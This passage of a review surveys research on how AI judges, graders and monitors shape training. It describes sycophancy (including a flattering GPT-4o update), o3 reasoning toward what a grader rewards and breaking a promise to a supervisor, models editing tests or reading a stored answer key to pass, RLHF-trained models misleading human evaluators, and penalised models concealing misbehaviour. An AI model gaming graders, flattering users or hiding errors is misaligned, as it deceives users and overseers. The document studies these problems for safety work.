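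Being told whose work they are judging can also bias judges. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated this effect from self-preference, which can come from a judge favoring its own style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times over. The models wrote no text, so judges could not recognize them by their writing style. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

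Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own selections once the analysis adjusted for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge. This analysis left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, and a small preference appeared when they were included. The experimenters then paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally and labelled each one "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Judges gave selections labelled as their own an average of 0.43 points more than those labelled as another model's, and whether the label was true made no significant difference.

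All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own and barely changed the others. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as someone else's. Six judges did both. In a repeat with research proposals rated from 1 to 10, the self-label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The label therefore does not simply make judges more generous, and nobody has explained why feasibility scores fell.

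These shifts mostly cancel in GRPO if every answer in a group has the same note or label, so they do little harm. They matter more when an answer must reach a fixed score to pass, or when a judge compares its own revision with another model's work.

People's opinions can sway a critic in the same way. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. The comments were more favourable when the user claimed to like the text and less favourable when the user claimed to dislike it. As in the other experiments, the sign of deference is a change in the critic's verdict on the same work. A critic that defers like this mostly repeats the user's opinion and adds reasons for it.

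### Learners that give in to mistaken criticism

A learner that takes criticism well changes its wrong answers and keeps its right ones. How often it accepts criticism is therefore a poor measure of this skill on its own. A learner that changes right and wrong answers equally often will lose accuracy if most of its original answers were right.

Some sycophancy figures don't reflect this distinction. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites a result from SycEval, a 2025 benchmark of mathematics and medical questions, in which models dropped their first answer for the user's 58.2% of the time. But about three quarters of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. These changes don't prove that the model was reasoning well, since a model that accepts any suggestion will also accept good ones, but they do mean that the figure overstates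 the damage.

A model may abandon a right answer even when no one objects to it. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to GSM8K problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. When the experimenters used the answer key to let it revise only its wrong answers, accuracy rose to 97.5%, so GPT-4 could fix some of its errors but could not tell which answers needed fixing.

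Today's models solve such problems almost without error, but the tendency to give in persists. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) followed five lines of open models from their first training on raw text to release. All the models, including those trained only on raw text, moved toward a claim in the prompt. The tendency to drop an answer they had already stated when the user objected was largely absent from the models trained only on raw text but present in every later version.

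The same experiments compared firmly held answers with loosely held ones. A model that weighed an objection on its merits would give up the loosely held answers more often. But when the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later versions gave up both kinds equally often. This is good evidence that they were responding to the objection rather than to any doubt it had exposed.

Researchers disagree about where the habit comes from. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) from 30 open model lines. They planted a verdict on a moral question and measured whether the model followed a user's opinion or abandoned the verdict under pressure. In most lines, the behaviour was present before the later stages of training. Their results may differ from those of the other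 experiments because the verdicts were planted and concerned moral questions, or because their measure combined two behaviours that the other experiments kept apart. Huang and Cai also found that the later stages, fine-tuning and preference training, mostly determine which questions a released model gives way on, so two models with the same average can be vulnerable on quite different questions.

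Training a model to imitate example answers can also make it more likely to give in, even before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that validating the user and avoiding direct advice both rose sharply at this stage in all three of its open model families. In one family, SmolLM3, the rate of giving up a right answer for a wrong one rose from 24.5% to 53.4%. A learner may therefore already be inclined to give in when it enters a feedback loop.

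The loop can strengthen the learner's habit of accepting corrections, depending on what decides the reward. Suppose a learner correctly adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 41, and the critic insists that the answer is 31. If an answer key scores the revision, the learner earns the reward for keeping 41 and nothing for changing to 31. If the same critic scores it, only changing to 31 earns the reward. The critic and learner will then agree more and more often, which will look like progress. A stronger critic makes fewer such mistakes, but a learner that has learned to accept every correction will still accept the ones that remain.

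Models that discuss a question have the same problem. When Jie Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate GSM8K problems over two rounds, they got 83% right. A majority vote among the same total number of separate answers got 88% right. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield had models of different ability debate and found that accuracy could fall as the debate went on, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Models often switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading the others' reasoning. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among models that answered separately.

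### Approval from users, and whether sycophancy is growing

A reward for approval can produce the same behaviour on a large scale. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote the following week that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

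The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company's standard tests had gone well, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

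These ratings came from people, so the episode shows what a flawed approval signal can do to a learner but is not evidence about AI critics. It may still be relevant to them, because many AI judges learned from human preferences. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people, and reward models trained on people's choices, sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one.

Sycophancy does not seem to be getting steadily worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (July 2026) examines the first replies of 102 models from 17 companies, using Claude Sonnet 4 to count the considerations for and against in each. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. The earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024 (the estimate is a decrease of 0.24 percentage points a year). *From Preference Data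 to Personalization* (2026) recounts early research which had suggested that larger models repeat a user's preferred answer more often. If that still held, one would expect sycophancy to have increased somewhat as models grew.

However, sycophancy may be easier to find in later replies than in first ones. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in 390 longer conversations designed to invite sycophancy. The failure rate ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. Telling the models to stick to the facts reduced sycophancy in all of them but made them colder toward people who deserved some sympathy.

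How sycophantic a model appears also depends on the benchmark. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* notes that two benchmarks ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly tests agreement about facts, and the least on ELEPHANT, which tests behaviors such as validation and indirectness. So a model that resists a mistaken correction may still give flattering criticism.

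### Learners that aim at what the grader wants

Training had made the updated GPT-4o more likely to give agreeable answers, and this did not require the model to know how OpenAI had trained it. A model can also form beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its output, and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. In one of the paper's examples, a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training received a request for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

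Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that goes round in circles collecting points, hacking the reward without having any concept of one. Models also seek reward without hacking it, as when a model considers writing code that merely passes the tests, decides that the grader would probably notice, and does the work properly. Its answer is right and the approval it earns looks honest, but it might behave differently if it thought the grader would miss the shortcut.

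Reward-seeking is hard to measure because, when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model whose goal is to do the task well. Describing an unusual grader in the prompt doesn't reliably separate them, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one case, a model decided to side with the user after reasoning that graders would reward this.

The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning to change what the model believed. They trained it on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals that presented a false claim as true, such as the claim that OpenAI's automated code grader rewards a particular way of writing a loop. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model had no such descriptions to imitate.

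Changing only the belief about the grader turned out not to be enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style, it may conclude that users like that style too, and adopt it to please them. So the researchers gave the model two beliefs in direct conflict. In one copy of the model, the grader $G$ prefers style $f$ and another party $D$, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite, $\neg f$. In a second copy the preferences are the other way round. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

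$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\, R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\, R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where logit turns a rate into log-odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. A model that ignores both parties scores zero, whatever style it normally uses.

Højmark and colleagues first tried this measure on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

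They then applied it to four checkpoints from the o3 run, using conflicts over three harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader over each of the other parties grew during training. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. Results changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. This suggests that reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

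The result for honesty is more worrying. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the task then turns out to be impossible without it. The table shows how often two checkpoints broke the promise after training on documents about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership want.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference in log-odds |
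|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke promises at a rate close to the 87% before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. It mostly stopped when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. An evaluator who saw only the 9% would have thought the model trustworthy. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

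Training a model to cheat also makes it more responsive to graders. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to pass by editing the tests. After this training, the effect of the grader's preference on one matter of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, which had picked up the cheating less strongly, the effect rose from 2 to 15 points.

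There are several reasons for caution. The rise during training comes from a single run, on checkpoints that had no safety training. The tasks were mostly short programs, and the documents described an automated code grader, not a model that writes criticism. The method also took a lot of adjustment to get working, so a null result could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. That uncertainty applies to the one attempt at replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), which tested the open model Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

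Models other than o3 also show signs of the underlying awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is evidence that the model was using the representation, but it does not show whose side the model would take in a conflict.

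A stronger judge may not help much here. It rewards bad work less often, so a reward-seeker will do good work more often while the judge is grading. But it can't penalise the motive, because both kinds of model give it the same answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account for OpenAI, recommends testing for reward-seeking at intervals during training instead of only at the end.

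### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The rise in o3 raises the question of which kinds of training encourage the habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

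Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates on a single kind of task. A trick that works only on that task can be reinforced up to 1,000 times, and so can the general strategy of working out what the grader checks. The model will probably learn the trick, since it is simpler and easier to find by chance. If the same 1,000 updates are spread over 100 kinds of task, each trick can be reinforced only about ten times, while the general strategy can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times.

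An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same conclusion. In it, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward comes to dominate if the training is varied enough. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research makes the related argument that widely applicable patterns of thought get reinforced in more situations.

Trying to do what the user asked is as general a strategy as reward-seeking, so variety in training should also favour it over narrow tricks. Which of the two gains more presumably depends on how common each was at the start and how often the grader rewards something other than what the user wanted. A grader that makes fewer errors would reduce the advantage of reward-seeking, but where it makes no errors, both strategies earn the same reward, so training wouldn't favour either.

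When a learner exploits a quirk of its judge, such as a word that always earns credit, a standard remedy is to add tasks where the quirk doesn't work. This should remove the narrow habit, but if the prediction is right, it may also give an advantage to a learner that works out what the judge will accept for each task.

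## How failures become harder for evaluators to see

When a model is trained on a judge's approval, a wrong answer is rewarded only if the judge misses the error, so the errors that survive training are increasingly ones the judge can't catch. The model's mistakes can therefore become harder to find even if it has no information about how the judge works.

Training has made mistakes harder to notice only if the same evaluator, with the same time and information, accepts a larger share of the wrong answers than before training. An evaluator may also miss a mistake because the task is hard or time is short, but would have missed it before training too.

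Even a rising false-positive rate can have an innocent explanation. Say 40 of a learner's 100 answers are wrong, and a reviewer catches the 20 with obvious mistakes but misses the 20 with subtle ones. The false-positive rate is 50%. If training fixes the obvious mistakes and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 100%, even though the learner has improved and the reviewer misses the same 20 errors as before. A fair test therefore uses only questions that the learner gets wrong both before and after training.

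### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when an evaluator sees only part of what a learner did, such as a log file, and rates what it believes happened. Let $J$ be the true average value of the learner's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value as it looks to the evaluator. If $E^+$ is the average amount by which the evaluator overrates the work and $E^-$ the average amount by which it underrates it, then

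$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

Ordinary training on the evaluator's ratings maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. If it produces behaviour that looks better than the best possible behaviour but is actually worse, then $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and $J$ is lower, so $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. Either the evaluator overrates the work more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or it underrates the work less while true value falls, which they call *overjustification*. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

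In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, the assistant earns more reward by suppressing them. More suspicion can cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log, and a very suspicious evaluator assumes the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to produce long logs to prove it did the work, even though the evaluator would rather not read them.

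The proof assumes that feedback is unlimited and that the same events always produce the same log. Training can do better if it accounts for what the evaluator can't see and what the evaluator assumes instead. In small simulations, this led to the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. But it requires an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, which is hard to obtain for a real person.

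### An experiment with people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in real evaluators. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward is based on human judgments.

The experiments used two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

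For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, a rule meant to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward resembled human verdicts, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.63 between two people's verdicts and only 0.49 between people's verdicts and true correctness.

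After the model was trained, 35 experienced readers judged the arguments, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
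|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, the false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers. True accuracy hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses these results, reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model.

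Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the innocent explanation above doesn't account for the rise. The evaluators also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on arguments from both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the untrained model's).

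The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests people wrote. One detection method did little better than chance on these programs, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code.

As a control, the researchers trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less. Most of the effect therefore came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

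### Problems with the experiment

The source of those flaws is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for QuALITY were given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but not for being supported by the passage.

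The learner was also missing most of the passage. The code cut it off after a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o estimated that the remaining text was too little to settle the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Because the learner usually couldn't find the right answer and the judge couldn't recognise it, training could improve little except the learner's persuasiveness.

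They then reran one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model, with these problems fixed. They switched to a newer Llama model with room for the whole passage, gave the whole passage to both the learner and the reward model, and had the learner reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance. They report no reward hacking in that run, but they define it as a rising reward with falling accuracy, so a model that became more persuasive without becoming less accurate would not count.

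According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators also lack the time to check long texts. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper describes the experiment as a standard training procedure. Someone running such a procedure would normally make sure the learner could see the text it was answering questions about.

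The rerun overturns the finding that accuracy failed to improve in this setting, but because it did not include human evaluators, it leaves open whether people would accept more of the answers that were still wrong. Nobody has rerun the programming experiment. The experiment's software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Most of the problems were intact, so this result seems more reliable than the one on reading, although it depends on ten students and is only just statistically significant.

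*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence from a case where the learner did have the relevant information. Llama-3-8B acted as an assistant in a simulated shop where customers could see only prices. Training it for immediate customer satisfaction made it more likely to claim that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted. Such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model had no information about whether the product had the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when its information showed that the product did not. The model's probability estimates suggest that training made it less inclined to report the facts but not much more confused about them.

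This fits Lang and colleagues' theory, since a customer who can't inspect the product is happier with good news. It doesn't show that the false claims became better written or more convincing, and anyone with the product details could have caught them.

### When the evaluator is a model

Wen and colleagues trained their models against reward models or automatic tests, not on the verdicts of the people the models misled. Answers that scored well on those measures also persuaded people. Zhou found the same kind of transfer between AI judges, where several judges accepted wrong answers that had been optimised against only one of them. Selection works the same way whether the evaluator is a person or an AI, and the theory about partial views assumes only that the evaluator can't see everything.

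However, some causes of the human errors don't apply to AI judges. A person can't read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, but a model can read them in seconds and write dozens of tests. A strong AI judge should catch most invented quotations if it has the whole passage. Extra ability helps much less when the judge can't see the passage, because a well-argued false claim about it looks like a well-argued true one. Giving the judge access to the evidence may therefore help more than using a stronger judge.

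A fixed AI judge can grade millions of answers without changing its standards, so training has many more chances to produce errors that the judge misses. Occasional human inspection will catch some of these errors because they would fool no person, such as the single brace that one mathematics judge accepted as an answer. Inspection is less likely to catch errors that persuade both people and models.

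Liang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini label four kinds of misleading language, including vague qualifiers and true statements that leave out something important. It matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of them agreed. But individual raters often disagreed with one another, so many of the texts had no clear human standard. A critic such as CriticGPT can help reviewers with difficult cases, but if its approval becomes the reward, training will also select for the faults it misses.

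### Monitors as a penalty during training

Another approach is to look for the misbehaviour directly. A *monitor* is a model or detector that flags suspected cheating so that training can withhold or subtract reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The main task was programming problems with a loophole that let the learner earn the reward without solving them.

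The study compared two realistic monitors with idealised ones. The realistic monitors were a much larger language model and a detector that read the learner's internal activity. Each idealised monitor used the true labels with some flipped at random, so that 90%, 70% or 50% were correct. Each setting had ten training runs.

More accurate monitors led to less reward hacking, and among the idealised monitors, the learner also became better at programming when the monitor was more accurate. An imperfect monitor could still work. With the 90% accurate one, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25 for a learner that could solve roughly 35% of the problems. An honest attempt earns a higher average reward when the learner succeeds more often, which may be why adding easier problems reduced reward hacking both with and without a monitor.

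The realistic monitors did worse than idealised ones of similar or lower accuracy. As with judges, consistent errors did more harm than random ones. Accuracy measured before training therefore overstated the protection a real monitor would give. More generally, penalising the visible signs of misbehaviour can teach a model to conceal it.

Monitors can still be useful as a penalty. Wong and colleagues used what they had learned to design better monitors for two other tasks, medical conversations and short biographies, and some of these monitors brought reward hacking back to its level before training.

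### Rewarding answers that are easy to check

If training can make errors harder to find, it might also make them easier to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, where *legibility* means how easily a reader can check an answer.

A GPT-4-family model trained with correct final answers as its only reward became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. So even a reward without errors can make answers harder to check if it doesn't depend on how they are written.

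Their alternative is a game, adapted from a 2021 proposal by Anil and colleagues, between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. Each round begins by training the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds. The prover then receives one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. As a "sneaky" prover, it should write *incorrect* solutions that the verifier accepts, and these become training examples for the next verifier. The reward for a solution is

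$$R = \begin{cases} s\,v' & \text{if } v' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v'$ is the verifier's score minus the average score for that batch of solutions to the problem. The sign $s$ is +1 if the solution's correctness matches what the prover's role requires, and −1 if it doesn't. A helpful prover whose solution scores 0.8 above average gets a reward of 0.8 if the solution is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. Among its wrong answers with above-average scores, a more convincing one gets a lower reward, whereas it would get a higher one if the judge's approval were the whole reward.

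Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. Its solutions also became easier for people to check, although no people took part in the training, and by the end they were as legible as the original model's. The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot, though that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as possibly flawed.

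*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correct answers. It calls this loss of accuracy in exchange for legibility the *legibility tax*.

Verifiers of intermediate size worked best for this purpose. Larger verifiers were harder to fool, but when the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well and wrote solutions that were hard to read. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable. The reason may be that a weak reader needs clearer explanations than a strong one, but Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. When they rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone, without regard to correctness, people did not become noticeably better at checking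 its solutions. This result too comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in accuracy by using two models. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer or makes a wrong answer convincing. In their experiment with Llama-2-7B, the solver got 57.0% of the problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. A model trained in a version of the original game got only 22.3%, perhaps partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

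The translated solutions were generally shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily. Both versions of the game also need the correct answers during training. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would still write checkable solutions when nobody knows the answer, but they trained on a single set of mathematics problems and did not test this.

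## Checks that do not depend on the judge's opinion

A judge's scores rise both when answers improve and when they only look better, so an independent check is needed to tell the two apart. The check's mistakes must differ from the judge's, and the learner must not train on the check's results.

A check adds little if it misses the same wrong answers as the judge, which is part of why Zhou's panels of judges failed. A model from another family tends to share fewer of the judge's mistakes, so even a weaker peer could supply useful rewards in Co-RL.

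Training on the check removes its advantage even if its mistakes start out unrelated to the judge's, because the reward then favours wrong answers that pass both. Using the check to choose among finished models has a milder version of the same effect. The winner among many candidates is usually partly lucky, so its score on the check overstates its quality.

### What ordinary checks can cover

The most direct check is a set of questions with known answers, kept out of training. Zhou used one to measure how far acceptance had risen above accuracy. But this works only for tasks with known answers, and any mistakes in the answer key carry over into the score. Small sets are also imprecise, since with eight questions one answer changes the score by 12.5 percentage points.

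Running a program tests what it does, no matter how well the code reads. But the tests cover only the cases someone thought to write. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the trained model's faulty programs tended to pass the few simple tests that people wrote.

Fixed rules, such as a word limit or a required format, give the same result however persuasive the output is. But they catch only the problems their author anticipated, and they can reject good work that takes an unexpected form.

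People can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but they can read only a small sample. If 1% of answers contain a certain fault, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty answer, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The reader still has to recognise the fault.

### A wrong label and a broken parser

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what happened in systems where such checks were missing or faulty. One model repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions and kept the version that scored best. Most of the tasks involved reviewing contracts and compliance documents. The loop optimized a score much as training does, though it changed prompts rather than weights.

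In one case, the answer key was wrong. A program converted human reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a certain piece of text, and when the text was missing, it marked the clause as compliant. An agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses was therefore labelled "compliant". The model under test correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then removed the tax-compliance rules from the model's instructions, which raised the score but made the model worse at its job.

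The other case came from an early prototype for improving a judge of code quality. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and its ratings differed from the reference scores by 0.96 points on average. The optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote loose prose that the scoring program could not read, and the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell to 0.92, so the system promoted the prompt that had no rubric.

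Giving every piece of code the same rating can score better on this measure than actually judging the code. If experts rate four pieces of code 2, 3, 3 and 4, a generous judge that rates them 4, 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1.25 points on average, while rating every piece 3 is off by only 0.5. The constant ratings give no information about which code is better, and checking whether ratings vary with quality would reveal this.

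In a single evaluation, either fault would only have produced a wrong score, but in a loop the score determines which version is kept, and the next round builds on that version. Comparing many candidates also makes a rare fault more likely to matter. Suppose one candidate in 50 triggers a fault that gives it the top score. The fault distorts 2% of single evaluations, but if a loop compares 20 candidates, there is a 33% chance that at least one triggers the fault and the loop selects a candidate on a false score.

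Rewriting the judge's rubric did not help much. Four rounds of clearer definitions and stricter rules left its exact agreement with the reference scores no better than before. Making it write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a weaker relative of making a judge commit to its own answer first. (Experts had scored only 15 of the 54 code collections; a model calibrated to the experts scored the rest.)

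Wahi therefore took the final decision away from the judging model. A model still reviews each proposed edit, but simple programs check it first, and their rejection stands even if the model approves. They limit the number of edits, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the required output format is unchanged. The system then repeats the evaluation and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen. It also hides some cases from the models that propose and review edits.

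Two further guardrails deal with cheating. In early runs, the models under test found a stored answer key and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to files. The cheating came to light because they matched the official answer to a badly written case, which treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation, something no one would conclude from an honest analysis. Wahi now runs evaluations without file access and plants such impossible cases, called *canaries*, so that a perfect score signals possible cheating.

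The log lists 13 rejections or reversals over about fifty rounds. Six were edits that lowered the pass rate after the reviewing model had approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The log is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because it counts the gutted prompt as an automatic rejection, while elsewhere, according to the paper, only a human audit caught it. On some tasks, a language model decides whether a case passes, so even a repeated evaluation depends on a judge's opinion.

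Hidden cases would probably not have prevented the deletion of the tax rules either. If those cases came through the same faulty program, their labels were also inverted, and deleting the rules would have raised the score on them too.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or exactly when the learner starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made both observable by planting a bias themselves. Their reward was

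$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The learner was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the step when the biased reward had clearly diverged from the clean one and the feature had clearly become common among top-scoring answers.

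| Planted preference | Start of exploitation, instruction following | Start of exploitation, health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Warm closing phrases | Not during the run | Step 68 |
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Three-part format | Step 301 | Not during the run |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

Part of the difference seems to come from how often a feature already accompanied good answers. In the first 60 steps, the odds of finding self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones. For the planted words and the warm closings on health questions, the odds were about equal. Within each dataset, the learner began using the features that went with good answers earlier, presumably because training spread them along with those answers. This pattern is based on six runs. The researchers suspect that the two remaining features were too rare for the learner to discover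 in time, so it might have exploited them too in a longer run.

The experiment also shows why the type of check matters. After training on instruction-following data, the learner scored 23.7 with the self-praise bonus and 33.3 with the clean reward on IFBench, which tests instructions that a program can verify. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares the answers, it scored 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 with the clean reward, so someone who looked only at Arena-Hard would have picked the hacked model.

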